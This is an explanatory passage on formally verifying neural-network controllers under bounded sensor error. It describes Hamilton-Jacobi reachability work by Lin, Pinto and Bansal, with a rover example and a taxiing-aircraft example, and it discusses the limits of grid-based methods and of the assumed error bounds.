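Another approach leaves the images out of the proof and assumes a limit on the error in the state estimate. If the true state is x, the controller receives x + e, where each entry of e stays within a fixed limit. The possible estimates form a box centred on x, like the permitted images around a handwritten 7 in a robustness query. Unlike the label in that query, the controller's command may change within the box, as long as every command it could give keeps the system safe.

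Suppose the cart's position reading has an error e of up to 0.1 in either direction. The next state is then x − (x + e)/2 = x/2 − e/2, which stays within 0.55 of the mark for any starting point in [−1, 1]. The crosswind contract similarly allowed for a sensor error of 0.25 metres.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies the idea to nonlinear plants. The method assigns each state a value V, the smallest safety margin the system would have at any time up to the horizon under the most harmful sensor errors. If V is positive, every run from that state is safe. A solver computes V on a grid of states, working backwards from the end of the horizon.

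At each grid state, the solver needs the set of commands the controller might give. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the network's output over the box of possible estimates. Because each state has its own box, the method keeps most of the link between state and action, which a single interval of commands for all states would lose.

In one test, a rover estimates its position from camera images in the dark. The error grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction until the rover switches on its headlights, which resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Bounding the network over a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. In a simpler version of the task, the verifier NNV was combined with a set-based reachability tool, and the region they marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9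 to 3.2 times the size of the one this method marked.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the rover has only three. The solver also approximates V numerically, so its result, unlike a flowpipe, is not a rigorous enclosure.

The larger uncertainty is whether the limits on sensor error are right. Lin and colleagues measured the errors of a taxiing aircraft's image network on test pictures from a flight simulator. The original controller, which was simple enough to analyse without a neural-network verifier, was safe for 20 seconds with error limits that contained 99.68% of the measured errors, but not with limits that contained 99.7%. If the aircraft took one picture per second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the 99.68% limits. The proof would not apply to those runs, though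 they would not necessarily end in an accident.

An error limit is nevertheless easier to check than a generator. Engineers can compare estimates with true positions on a real runway and see how often the error exceeds the limit, but it is hard to tell whether a generator could have produced a given photograph. Engineers can also redesign the system to fit the limit. Lin and colleagues found other settings for the taxiing controller that remained safe at 99.7%. They also calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and used the result to decide when to switch on its headlights.
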